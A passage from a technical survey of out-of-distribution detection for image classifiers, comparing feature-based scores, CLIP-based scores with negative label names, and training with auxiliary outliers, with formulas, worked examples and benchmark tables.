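Developers compute the class means and the covariance matrix from these normalized features, and the detector normalizes new inputs in the same way. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes that the change adds no settings. Normalization lowered the SwinV2-B's FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. Müller and Hein also tested 17 kinds of simple artificial image and counted a failure when the detector accepted more than 10% of the images of one kind. With this network, the original score failed on 10 kinds and the normalized score failed on none.

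Across 44 ImageNet-1K networks and five OOD datasets, normalization lowered the Mahalanobis score's average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. It made results worse on three networks: a ResNet-50 and two ViTs from a training recipe that already produces feature vectors of similar length. The relative score averaged 41.8% without normalization, slightly better than the original Mahalanobis score, and 38.9% with it. Mahalanobis++ was better than both versions of the relative score.

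Normalization also discards the length of the feature vector, which could help to detect OOD inputs if their vectors tend to be shorter than those of ID inputs. Earlier researchers had found this pattern, but Müller and Hein show that it does not hold for networks in general.

### Distance to stored training pictures

Nearest-neighbor detection, usually abbreviated KNN, makes no assumption about the shape of a class. Developers store the normalized feature vector of every training picture, or of a sample of them. For a new input, the detector finds the $k$-th closest stored vector, $\hat{h}_{(k)}$, and uses the negative distance to it:

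$$S(x) = -\lVert \hat{h}(x) - \hat{h}_{(k)} \rVert$$

The main setting is $k$. If $k$ is 1, a single odd training picture can make an unfamiliar input look familiar. If $k$ is larger than the number of training pictures of a rare kind, ordinary inputs of that kind will appear far from the data.

KNN needs much more storage than the Mahalanobis score. Storing the ResNet-50 features of ImageNet-1K's more than a million training pictures takes over 8 gigabytes, compared with about 25 megabytes for the class means and the covariance matrix. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) add that developers must maintain a searchable index and update it when the ID data change. As a compromise, they propose grouping similar training pictures within each class and storing only the lowest and highest value of each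 feature in each group. Their score counts how many of a new picture's features fall outside the ranges of the best-fitting group in the predicted class. A higher count means "more OOD", the reverse of the usual convention.

The stored features can cause errors. In *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that some of a ResNet-50's training features lay far from the average and were closer to certain OOD pictures than to ordinary ID ones. They limited every stored feature to a range that covers a chosen percentage of the training values, which lowered KNN's FPR95 on iNaturalist by 5.65%. They class iNaturalist as near-OOD, but most recent papers class it as far-OOD, meaning plainly different from the known classes.

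If the network gives violins and violas the same features, a score computed from those features can't distinguish them, whatever $k$ or clipping range is used.

### ViM: combining the features with the logits

ViM (virtual-logit matching), published by Haoqi Wang and colleagues in 2022, combines the logits with some of the feature information they leave out. It relies on the fact that training features vary mostly within a smaller subspace of their 2,048 dimensions, much as points near a sheet of paper vary mostly along the sheet.

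Developers find and store the $D$ directions in which the training features vary most. For a new input, the detector splits the feature vector into a part within the subspace spanned by these directions and a remainder $r(x)$, called the residual. If you picture the subspace as a sheet of paper, the residual's length is the input's height above the sheet. A long residual means the features combine in a way that is rare in the training data.

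ViM multiplies the length of the residual by a constant $\alpha$ and treats the result as the logit of an extra class, "none of these". The constant makes this virtual logit as large, on average, as the maximum logit on training pictures, so developers can compute it without OOD data. Softmax then gives the extra class a probability:

$$p_0(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha \lVert r(x) \rVert}}{e^{\alpha \lVert r(x) \rVert} + e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

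A higher $p_0$ means "more OOD". Since $p_0$ depends only on the difference between the virtual logit and the energy score, an equivalent score with the usual sign is

$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = S_{\text{energy}}(x) - \alpha \lVert r(x) \rVert$$

A picture therefore scores highly only if it has large logits and a short residual. Developers have to choose $D$. If it is too small, the residual includes ordinary variation between ID pictures, and if it is too large, hardly any residual remains.

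### Clipping and pruning activations

Another group of methods changes the features and then computes an ordinary logit-based score, usually energy, from the changed version. ReAct, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2021, starts from the observation that OOD inputs often produce a few abnormally large features. It replaces every feature above a cap $c$ with $c$:

$$\tilde{h}_i(x) = \min(h_i(x), c)$$

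With a cap of $c = 2$, the features (1, 0.5, 9) become (1, 0.5, 2). If the 9 was the only reason for a large "cat" logit, both that logit and the score fall. The detector stores only the cap, which developers usually set at a chosen percentile of the feature values on ID data.

ASH, from 2023, works on each input separately and stores nothing except a percentage. It sets that share of the features, starting with the smallest, to zero. In the version called ASH-S, it then multiplies the remaining features by

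$$\exp\left(\frac{\text{sum of all features before pruning}}{\text{sum of the features kept}}\right)$$

SCALE computes the same kind of multiplier but applies it to all features and removes none. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) explains that this avoids the loss of classification accuracy that comes with pruning.

The multiplier depends on how evenly the activation is spread. For example, the features (4, 3, 2, 1) and (8, 2, 0, 0) of two inputs both add up to 10. The larger half of the features adds up to 7 for the first input and 10 for the second, so the ratios are 10/7 and 10/10, and the multipliers are about 4.2 and 2.7. ASH-S and SCALE therefore help if familiar inputs tend to spread their activation over more features than unfamiliar ones. The percentage determines how many features count as large, and developers have to tune it for each network.

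### How the feature scores compare

Kim and Yoon tested these scores on ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50, Swin-B and ViT-B. The table gives their averages over five OOD datasets, next to the averages from Müller and Hein's 44 networks.

| Score | FPR95, 3 networks | AUROC, 3 networks | FPR95, 44 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 66.4% | 80.8% | 52.7% |
| ReAct with energy | 62.7% | 82.7% | 51.0% |
| ASH-S | 79.3% | 45.2% | 90.7% |
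| SCALE | 66.1% | 74.2% | not tested |
| KNN | 63.1% | 83.4% | 48.9% |
| ViM | 54.7% | 85.9% | 41.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 62.9% | 80.2% | 42.5% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 47.4% | 87.8% | 34.9% |
| MahaVar | 44.7% | 88.6% | not tested |

The averages combine very different results from different networks. ASH-S and SCALE were the best scores on ResNet-50, with AUROCs of about 90%, inferred from the reported figures. ASH-S had AUROCs of 23.2% on Swin-B and 22.7% on ViT-B, much worse than chance, while SCALE had 63.6% and 68.6%.

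A likely reason is that the last features of Swin-B and ViT-B can be negative, while those of a ResNet cannot because they come out of a ReLU. Positive and negative features partly cancel in a sum, so for Swin-B and ViT-B the ratio in the multiplier no longer measures how evenly the activation is spread.

The type of network doesn't explain all of the variation, though. Müller and Hein measured an FPR95 of 80.3% for ASH-S on an ordinary ResNet-50, but 40.6% on a ResNet-50 trained with a loss that groups pictures of the same class, the best result of any score they tried on that network. On ConvNeXt-B they measured 99.5%, while *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) reports 54.5% for a network of the same type. The two teams used partly different OOD datasets, but that difference seems too small to account for the gap, so the trained weights or the settings probably differed as well. A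 developer who adopts one of these scores would need to test it on the exact network in use.

MahaVar, Kim and Yoon's own method, adds a term to Mahalanobis++ that depends on the distances to all classes:

$$S(x) = -\min_k d_k(x) + \alpha \, \text{Var}_k[d_k(x)]$$

Training tends to pull the features of each class together and push the class means apart until they are roughly equidistant, a pattern called neural collapse. A familiar picture should then be close to one mean and far from the others. With three classes, its distances to the means might be 1, 9 and 9, which have a variance of about 14. An unfamiliar picture might have distances of 6, 8 and 8, with a variance of about 0.9.

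The variance is a weak score by itself, with an AUROC of 59.9%. Added to Mahalanobis++, it raised the AUROC by about 1.2 points on ResNet-50 and Swin-B but only 0.3 on ViT-B. ViT-B has 768 features, too few for 1,000 equally distant means, which need at least 999 dimensions. Kim and Yoon chose $\alpha$ with validation images from OpenImage-O, a varied photo collection that is also one of the five test datasets. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.2 on ResNet-50 lowered the validation AUROC from 92.75% to 89.30%.

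DAVIS changes how the network produces the features. Many image networks compute each feature at every position of a coarse grid over the picture and then average over the grid, which can hide a strong response in one corner. DAVIS either takes the largest value instead or adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average. On Swin-B, adding the standard deviation lowered KNN's average FPR95 from 69.1% to 37.2% on five far-OOD datasets, while taking the largest value lowered it only to 66.7%.

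Hassan and colleagues did not use OOD images to tune the method, but their main results give the best combination for each network (KNN for Swin-B and SCALE for ResNet-50). Developers would have to make that choice without seeing OOD test results.

### Classes given as words

Every score so far requires a network trained on labeled pictures of the known classes. CLIP needs only the names of the classes. Its image encoder turns a picture into a vector $h$, and its text encoder turns a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" into a vector $e$ of the same length. Training on 400 million captioned pictures made the vectors of matching pictures and captions point in similar directions, and those of mismatched ones in different directions. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, measures how closely their directions agree.

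CLIP classifies a picture by comparing $h$ with the vector $e_k$ of each class name and picking the class whose vector is most similar. Adding or removing a name therefore changes the label space without retraining.

Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, introduced a score for this setting called maximum concept matching (MCM):

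$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{\cos(h, e_k)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\cos(h, e_j)/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$ is a temperature. Liang, Hou and colleagues point out that this is the same computation as the maximum softmax probability, with similarities in place of logits. It has the same weakness, because the probabilities are conditional on the picture showing one of the listed classes.

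### Negative names

A text encoder offers a way around this weakness, because developers can also write down names of things that are *not* on the list. NegLabel, a 2024 detector by Jiang and colleagues, picks $M$ such negative names and divides the picture's similarity to the ID names by its similarity to all names together:

$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\cos(h, e_k)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\cos(h, e_k)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\cos(h, e_j^-)/\tau}}$$

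Here $e_j^-$ is the vector of the $j$-th negative name. Suppose the ID names are "cat" and "dog", the negative names are "airplane" and "mountain", and $\tau$ is 0.01. The similarities below are invented:

| Picture | cat | dog | airplane | mountain | MCM | With negative names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred pet, cat or dog | 0.260 | 0.255 | 0.160 | 0.150 | 0.62 | 0.99996 |
| Airplane | 0.180 | 0.170 | 0.290 | 0.200 | 0.73 | 0.00002 |

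MCM ranks the airplane above the pet because the choice between "cat" and "dog" is slightly clearer for the airplane. Adding negative names corrects the order, because both ID names then count in the numerator and uncertainty between them no longer lowers the score.

The negative names represent $\mathcal{Y}_{\text{OOD}}$, the unlisted labels. If $R$ is the sum over ID names divided by the sum over negative names, the score is $R/(R+1)$, which has the same form as the posterior probability that an input is ID when ID and OOD inputs are equally common. The estimate's quality depends on how well a finite list of names represents the inputs that might occur.

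NegLabel takes its candidate negative names from a large vocabulary such as WordNet and keeps those whose text vectors are least similar to those of the ID class names. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) object in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* that CLIP learned to compare pictures with texts, not texts with one another, so a word can be far from every class name and still match pictures of a known class. In one of their examples, a picture of a Triceratops matched "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, better than it matched "Triceratops". In another kind of error, weak matches to many negative names together outweigh the match to the correct class, although no single one does.

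Their method, InterNeg, chooses negative names by comparing them with pictures. For each class, it averages the image vectors of 16 training pictures into a vector $m_k$ and measures how far the class's own name is from it:

$$b_k = 1 - \cos(e_k, m_k)$$

A candidate with text vector $e$ qualifies only if it matches the pictures of each class less well than that class's own name does, meaning $1 - \cos(e, m_k) > b_k$ for every class $k$. InterNeg adds up the margins by which each candidate passes this test across all classes and keeps the 2,000 candidates with the largest totals.

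InterNeg also adapts during use. If a picture scores below 0.35, the detector searches for an artificial text vector that matches the picture as closely as possible. If that vector passes the same test as the candidate names, InterNeg adds it to the negative list, so similar pictures score lower afterward.

Xu and colleagues compared InterNeg with other detectors on ImageNet-1K, all using CLIP ViT-B/16. AdaNeg, an earlier method, stores test pictures it has classified with high confidence and compares new pictures with them. Each cell gives FPR95, then AUROC.

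| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 79.0% / 60.1% | 68.5% / 84.8% |
| NegLabel | 69.5% / 75.2% | 23.7% / 94.9% |
| AdaNeg | 67.5% / 76.7% | 17.3% / 96.4% |
| InterNeg | 65.4% / 82.2% | 17.0% / 96.7% |

Negative names help a great deal with far-OOD pictures but much less with near-OOD ones. InterNeg's FPR95 was 18.17% on Textures but 60.90% on NINCO, so at that threshold it accepted most of the NINCO pictures. MahaVar, averaged over three ordinary classifiers, did slightly better on NINCO, with 59.0%, but accepted 35.8% of Textures. InterNeg may do worse on NINCO partly because it favors names that are far from every known class. If "violin" is a known class, InterNeg is unlikely to pick "viola", although names that close are the ones needed to detect near-OOD pictures.

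Most of InterNeg's advantage comes from adapting to the test pictures. On a separate group of four OOD datasets, NegLabel had an average FPR95 of 25.4%. Choosing the names with InterNeg's method lowered this to 24.1%, and adding the artificial text vectors lowered it to 14.0%. Because InterNeg adapts during testing, a picture's score depends on which pictures came before it. Shuffling the order made little difference in Xu and colleagues' tests, and InterNeg still outperformed AdaNeg when OOD pictures were rare. But each test contained many OOD pictures from the same dataset, and a system that receives each kind of unknown object only once would probably gain less.

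### Zero-shot and few-shot detection

Researchers call methods such as MCM and NegLabel zero-shot because these methods don't train the network on pictures of the known classes. The term refers only to training, so it also covers InterNeg, which uses 16 labeled pictures of each ImageNet-1K class (16,000 in all) but leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. Xu and colleagues found that four pictures per class were enough for InterNeg to outperform its closest competitor.

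Few-shot methods train on a small number of ID pictures, for example one or four per class in the tests by Liang, Hou and colleagues. They usually leave most of CLIP unchanged and learn a prompt, a short series of vectors that replaces words such as "a photo of a". LoCoOp also uses parts of the training pictures that are unrelated to the class, such as the background, as examples of what the class is not. NegPrompt learns additional prompts that describe the absence of a class.

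On the same four OOD datasets, Xu and colleagues list an average FPR95 of 28.7% for LoCoOp and 23.0% for NegPrompt, both few-shot methods, compared with 43.9% for MCM. NegLabel, which requires no training, falls between the two few-shot methods at 25.4%, so a few labeled images do not seem to give a large advantage over a good list of negative names.

More training can help with pictures close to the known classes. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe one such method, SynOOD, in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. For example, it uses an image generator to turn a picture of a panda into one that shows only bamboo and railings in the same style. It then trains an added layer and some of the negative-name vectors on such pictures. Li, Jiang and colleagues report an FPR95 11.13% lower than that of earlier methods on an ImageNet-1K benchmark.

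Liang, Hou and colleagues note that external vocabularies generally help only with semantic shift, where the input shows something with a different name. More training pictures won't remove this limit on name-based methods. Detecting semantic shift suits the label-based definition of OOD, but a factory that wants to catch a scratched part or a faulty camera may have no suitable noun for the problem.

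### When pretraining has covered the unknown classes

Miyai and colleagues count an image as OOD when its class is not on the user's list of names, because CLIP's training data probably cover most objects in the usual test sets. The same overlap affects ordinary classifiers, because developers often pretrain them on ImageNet-21K before training them on ImageNet-1K. ImageNet-OOD takes its new classes from ImageNet-21K, so a network pretrained on all of ImageNet-21K has already trained on labeled images of those classes.

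Müller and Hein's results show how much pretraining can help. The table compares networks of the same type with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining, listing each network's accuracy on ImageNet-1K and the average FPR95 of Mahalanobis++ on the five OOD datasets.

| Network | FPR95 without | FPR95 with | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 37.5% | 21.0% | 85.5% | 87.6% |
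| SwinV2-B | 40.1% | 26.7% | 84.6% | 87.1% |
| DeiT3-B | 46.7% | 32.5% | 85.1% | 86.7% |

The networks may detect the OOD pictures because they saw similar ones during pretraining. But pretraining also improved accuracy on the known classes, so it may instead have produced better features. Separating the two explanations would require comparing a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K without the OOD test classes with one pretrained on a collection of the same size that includes them.

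With negative names, the overlap can be more direct, because the name of an "unknown" class may be on the negative list. InterNeg's FPR95 on iNaturalist was only 0.40%. WordNet contains many names of plants and animals, and several of the negative names that Xu and colleagues show are plants, including "dwarf golden chinkapin". The low FPR95 may therefore depend on a good match between the vocabulary and the test pictures.

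When Xu and colleagues replaced the WordNet vocabulary with a list called Common-20K, average FPR95 on the four OOD datasets rose from 14.0% to 28.8% for InterNeg and from 25.4% to 43.0% for NegLabel.

The label-based definition still works in all these cases. A picture of a chinkapin is OOD for a cat-and-dog classifier even if the network's pretraining data included chinkapins, and a user who wants only cats and dogs is right to reject it. A detector that has learned the names and appearance of thousands of unlisted objects can reject such a picture by recognizing what it shows. It can't do this for a machine part designed last month, which has no entry in WordNet and no captioned pictures in the training data. Good results on chinkapins are therefore weak evidence that the detector would reject the part. Testing this would require classes that appeared after the pretraining data were collected.

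## Training with auxiliary unlabeled outliers

Auxiliary outliers are inputs that developers assume to be OOD and use in training. They need no class labels because they all have the same training target, which can be an even split of probability between the known classes, a low energy score, or an extra class for everything else.

Labels on the outliers can still help when they are available. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a 2021 dermatology study by Roy and colleagues that used pictures of other skin diseases, labeled by disease, as outliers. A classifier that gave the outlier diseases their own classes and added up the probabilities of those classes detected further unseen diseases much better than one that treated all the outliers as a single class.

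### Outlier Exposure

Outlier Exposure (OE), which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds one term to the usual training loss. If $f_k(x)$ is the softmax probability of class $k$, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \text{ID}}\left[-\log f_y(x)\right] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \text{outliers}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log f_k(x')\right]$$

The first term is small when the classifier gives the correct class of an ID input a high probability. The second is smallest when an outlier's probabilities are all equal to $1/K$. With two classes, the loss on an outlier is 0.69 for an even split and 2.31 for probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Hendrycks and colleagues set $\lambda$, the weight of the outlier term, to 0.5 for images and 1 for text. After training, the detector uses the MSP as before.

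For most image experiments, Hendrycks et al. took a trained classifier and trained it for ten more passes through the data. The outliers for the CIFAR classifiers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web pictures, with every picture that also appears in CIFAR removed. They chose $\lambda$, the weight on the outlier loss, using separate validation outliers, whereas ODIN's developers had tuned their settings for each test dataset.

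The table gives averages over several OOD test sets. OOD was the positive class, so FPR95 here is the share of ID images wrongly rejected.

| Known classes | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, OE | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| 365 kinds of scene | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |

OE also worked on text. With sentences from Wikipedia as outliers, the AUROC of a classifier of newsgroup topics rose from 82.7% to 97.7%.

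The same idea improved density models. Hendrycks and colleagues further trained their PixelCNN++ model of CIFAR-10 with a loss that pushed the density of outliers below that of in-distribution images by a fixed margin. Its AUROC for detecting house numbers rose from 15.8% to 75.8%, but it still rejected 86.9% of CIFAR-10 images at the threshold that caught 95% of the house numbers.

### Which outliers are useful

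Artificial outliers helped the classifiers much less than real ones. When Hendrycks and colleagues distorted images with noise and used them as outliers, the classifier quickly learned to recognize the noise and became no better at detecting anything else. They also generated outliers with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce realistic pictures by competing with a second network trained to spot fakes. A CIFAR-10 classifier had an FPR95 of 32.3% without outliers and 37.3% with pictures from the GAN. Further training on real outliers lowered it to 11.8%.

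The variety of the outliers mattered more than their quantity. With ten classes of CIFAR-100 as outliers, a CIFAR-10 classifier reached an average AUPR of 78.5%. Thirty classes raised this to 85.1%, but fifty raised it only to 85.3%. When the datasets were swapped, the ten classes of CIFAR-10 hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier. Reducing the Tiny Images outliers to 50,000 pictures made detection only negligibly worse.

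The training outliers did not have to resemble the OOD test inputs. A house-number classifier became better at detecting emojis after training with natural images as outliers. It seems more important that the outliers resemble the ID data in superficial ways. Otherwise the network can learn an incidental difference, such as text formatting, and ignore the content. Hendrycks and colleagues found that making the Wikipedia sentences more like the ID text improved detection significantly, and Bitterwolf and colleagues consider it vital that no easily detected detail distinguishes the outliers from the ID data.

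Emphasizing difficult outliers in training does not always improve detection. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to the outliers that the network handled worst, detection improved on the hardest OOD inputs but became slightly worse on noise.

Tiny Images is no longer available. Its creators had copied more than 53,000 nouns from WordNet and automatically downloaded pictures for each one. In 2020, Abeba Birhane and Vinay Prabhu showed that the collection contained offensive pictures. They also found racist and misogynistic labels, according to Science Foundation Ireland's *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020). The creators apologized and withdrew the collection. According to Silicon Republic's *80m images used to train AI pulled*, they said it would not return and asked researchers to stop using it.

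Bitterwolf and colleagues switched to OpenImages, a collection of nearly nine million photographs, and wrote in 2022 that no standard replacement for Tiny Images had yet emerged. Fukuda and Aizawa still used a 300,000-image subset of Tiny Images in *Taylor Outlier Exposure* (2024).

Theory gives a partial account of when outliers help. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove a bound on the expected loss that a trained network will have on ID data and real OOD data together. Apart from sampling error, it is at most

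$$\text{(lowest possible loss with the auxiliary outliers)} + \alpha L \, W(\text{real OOD}, \text{auxiliary})$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the OOD loss, $L$ limits how quickly that loss can change from one input to another, and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the inputs of one distribution must be moved to turn it into the other. The bound gets looser as the auxiliary outliers become less like the real ones. But it is only an upper limit, so detection can still work when the distance is large, as it did with the emojis.

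To reduce the effect of this distance, Wang and colleagues search the network's feature space for the hardest variations of the auxiliary outliers within a fixed distance of the originals, then train on those variations. On the CIFAR benchmarks, this lowered average FPR95 by 1.99 to 13.46 points compared with OE.

### An energy margin or an extra class

Liu and colleagues use outliers to change the energy score directly. If $S(x)$ is the energy score, they add this term to the classification loss:

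$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{ID}}\left[\max(0,\, a - S(x))^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \text{outliers}}\left[\max(0,\, S(x') - b)^2\right], \qquad a > b$$

ID inputs have no penalty if they score above $a$, and outliers have none if they score below $b$. For example, if $a$ is 20 and $b$ is 5, an ID picture with a score of 12 has a penalty of 64, and an outlier with the same score has a penalty of 49.

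Ordinary training does not fix the overall level of the logits, so the margin loss can raise it for ID inputs and lower it for outliers without changing the class probabilities.

Liu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with a margin loss, using Tiny Images as outliers. Its average FPR95, with ID as the positive class, fell to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for OE. For CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 with the margin loss was 10.55 points lower than with OE.

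Developers can also add a $(K+1)$th class to the softmax and label every outlier with it. The simplest score is one minus the probability of this class. Hendrycks and colleagues found such a classifier less competitive than one trained with outlier exposure (OE), but Bitterwolf and colleagues later found little difference between the two.

An extra class has an advantage when some known classes have far fewer training pictures than others. A classifier tends to be unsure about its rare classes, so its predictions for them can look like the even split that OE teaches it to give outliers. Feng, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning*, call the uniform target ineffective for such data and use an outlier class instead. They also choose equal numbers of outliers that the network would confuse with common classes, outliers that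 it would confuse with rare classes, and outliers in between. Hendrycks and colleagues had suggested the simpler change of replacing the even split with the class proportions in the training data.

### What the ideal solutions would compute

Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out which score each of the three objectives would produce if training succeeded perfectly. For an input $x$, let $p$ be the probability that it comes from the ID data rather than the outliers in the training mixture. Let $q_k$ be the probability of class $k$ given that $x$ is ID, and let $m$ be the largest $q_k$.

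Under OE, an input is ID with probability $p$ and then has label $k$ with probability $q_k$. With probability $1-p$ it is an outlier, whose target is $1/K$ for every class. The expected loss at $x$ is therefore proportional to

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[p\, q_k + \frac{1-p}{K}\right] \log f_k(x)$$

The bracketed weights sum to one, and the sum is smallest when the predicted probabilities equal them. The ideal prediction is therefore a mixture of the correct class probabilities and an even split, and its largest probability is

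$$S_{\text{OE}} = p\,m + \frac{1-p}{K} = p\left(m - \frac{1}{K}\right) + \frac{1}{K}$$

With an extra class, the ideal network gives known class $k$ the probability $p\,q_k$ and the extra class the probability $1-p$. Developers can score an input by one minus the extra class's probability, which is $p$, or by the largest probability among the known classes, which is $p\,m$.

For the energy margin, the expected penalty at an input whose score lies between $b$ and $a$ is $p\,(a-S)^2 + (1-p)(S-b)^2$. It is smallest when

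$$S = p\,a + (1-p)\,b = b + p\,(a-b)$$

This increases with $p$, so the ideal energy score ranks inputs exactly as $p$ does.

A classifier with ten classes receives two inputs. Input A very likely belongs to a known class ($p = 0.90$), but it is unclear which one ($m = 0.50$). Input B is slightly more likely to be an outlier than not ($p = 0.46$), but if it belongs to a known class, there is little doubt which one ($m = 0.97$).

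| Score | Training method | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | Extra class; energy margin gives the same order | 0.900 | 0.460 |
| $p\,m$ | Extra class, largest known-class probability | 0.450 | 0.446 |
| $p(m - 1/K) + 1/K$ | OE | 0.460 | 0.500 |

The first two scores rank A higher, but OE ranks B higher because subtracting $1/K$ from $m$ reduces it by a larger proportion when the input's class is uncertain. This effect shrinks as the number of classes grows. With 1,000 classes and the same $p$ and $m$, the OE scores would be 0.450 for A and 0.447 for B, so A would rank higher again.

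If real OOD inputs had the same distribution as the training outliers, $p$ would be the best possible score, because it ranks inputs by the likelihood ratio, and OE would make avoidable errors. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a classifier that identifies which country issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin shows the country's own design and the other is common to all countries. A photograph of the common side gives no information about the country, so the ideal prediction is an even split across countries. OE also trains the network to predict an even split for outliers such as poker chips, so its score cannot separate chips from the common side. A network with an extra class can easily separate them.

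### When the real inputs differ from the outliers

Including $m$ in the score can help when the OOD test inputs differ from the training outliers, as they do in practice. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared the methods on the same type of network, with OpenImages as the training outliers. The table gives FPR95, with ID as the positive class. The known classes are those of CIFAR-10 in the first three columns and those of CIFAR-100 in the last.

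| Method and score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Average of seven OOD sets | CIFAR-100 known, CIFAR-10 unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, MSP | 47.9% | 60.4% | 53.0% | 80.6% |
| OE | 9.6% | 54.1% | 15.2% | 84.6% |
| Energy margin | 10.4% | 65.6% | 18.6% | 92.8% |
| Extra class, $p$ | 2.4% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 93.9% |
| Extra class, $p\,m$ | 7.5% | 55.2% | 16.5% | 84.5% |

Training with outliers helped greatly on house numbers. It helped little or not at all when the unknown classes came from the other CIFAR dataset, and when CIFAR-100 was the known data, every method did worse than the ordinary classifier. The scores that depend only on $p$ did worst.

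A likely reason is that the network learned to tell CIFAR pictures from OpenImages pictures. Pictures in the two CIFAR datasets are similar in size, framing and quality, so a network trained on one dataset is likely to treat pictures from the other as known. In a related experiment, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a binary discriminator together with a CIFAR-100 classifier. The discriminator separated CIFAR-100 pictures from OpenImages test pictures with an AUROC of 99.9%, but its AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 was only 47.8%, no better than chance.

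The methods had nearly the same average FPR95 over five combinations of ID data and outliers: 19.5% for OE, 19.3% for the extra class with $p$ and 19.6% with $p\,m$. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend $p\,m$ as the safest choice when developers do not know what to expect, because it uses the classifier's confidence but can still separate coins from poker chips.

Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the energy margin performed slightly worse than OE on CIFAR-10, the reverse of what Liu and colleagues found. The two studies used different test sets, outliers and training procedures. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the OE network with outliers from the start, but used outliers with the energy margin only for the final ten passes. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained classifier for both methods.

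### Outliers that include known classes

Unlabeled pictures collected from the web usually include some examples of the known classes. So do the inputs a classifier receives in use, which researchers call wild data. Wild data is attractive as a source of outliers because it includes the kinds of OOD input the classifier actually receives.

Suppose a share $\rho$ of the wild data is OOD and the rest has the same distribution as the labeled ID data. A network trained to tell labeled ID inputs from wild ones estimates the ratio of their densities. If $r$ is the likelihood ratio between ID and OOD, this ratio is

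$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{ID})}{(1-\rho)\,p(x \mid \text{ID}) + \rho\,p(x \mid \text{OOD})} = \frac{r}{(1-\rho)\,r + \rho}$$

The posterior increases with $r$ for any $\rho$ above zero, so an ideal discriminator ranks inputs in the best possible order even if only 5% of its "outliers" are really OOD. But the differences between posteriors become very small when $\rho$ is small. With clean outliers and equal amounts of both kinds of data, inputs with $r$ between 1 and infinity have posteriors between 0.5 and 1. With $\rho = 0.05$, the same inputs all fall between 0.500 and 0.513. A real network trained on limited data is unlikely to estimate such small differences accurately.

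Some methods therefore try to separate the two parts of the wild data. WOODS (Katz-Samuels et al., 2022) trains a detector to reject as many wild inputs as possible while limiting how many labeled ID inputs it rejects and how many it misclassifies. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 wild inputs are OOD and the detector may reject at most 5% of ID inputs. It will then reject about 450 of the 9,000 ID inputs in the wild data, so any rejections beyond that number must be OOD inputs.

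SAL, a 2024 method by Du and colleagues, begins by explicitly separating candidate outliers from the rest of the unlabeled data. For each unlabeled input, it computes the gradient of the classification loss, using the predicted class as the label, and subtracts the average gradient of the labeled ID data. It then finds the direction in which these differences are largest and selects the inputs whose differences extend far along that direction as candidate outliers. Finally, it trains a binary classifier to distinguish these candidates from the labeled data.

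Both methods assume that the known inputs in the wild data are distributed like the labeled ones. If a hospital changes its scanner, its new images of known diseases will differ from the labeled images, and a detector trained this way may learn to reject them. SAL also requires OOD inputs to have unusual gradients, so it would leave violas among the known inputs if the network processed them exactly like violins.

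Fukuda and Aizawa change the loss and leave the mixture as it is. They noticed that OE penalizes ID pictures hidden among the outliers more than real outliers. Suppose a network with ten classes gives one of these ID pictures a probability of 0.9991 for one class and 0.0001 for each of the others. Its OE loss is 8.3. A real outlier with a probability of 0.55 for one class and 0.05 for each of the others has a loss of only 2.8. The ID picture therefore has more influence on training, and it makes the network less confident in a correct prediction.

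Their method, TaylorOE, replaces $-\log f_k$ with the first $t$ terms of its Taylor series:

$$-\log f_k = (1-f_k) + \frac{(1-f_k)^2}{2} + \frac{(1-f_k)^3}{3} + \dots$$

With two terms, the losses in the example are 1.35 and 1.32. More importantly, the loss levels off when the network is very confident, so a confidently classified picture has almost no effect on training. Fukuda and Aizawa print factorials in the denominators, which does not give the series for the logarithm, but their version levels off in the same way.

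They tested the method with CIFAR-10 pictures mixed into the outliers. The table gives FPR95 on SVHN.

| Share of real outliers | OE | TaylorOE |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28.4% | 15.1% |
| 10% | 13.1% | 6.8% |
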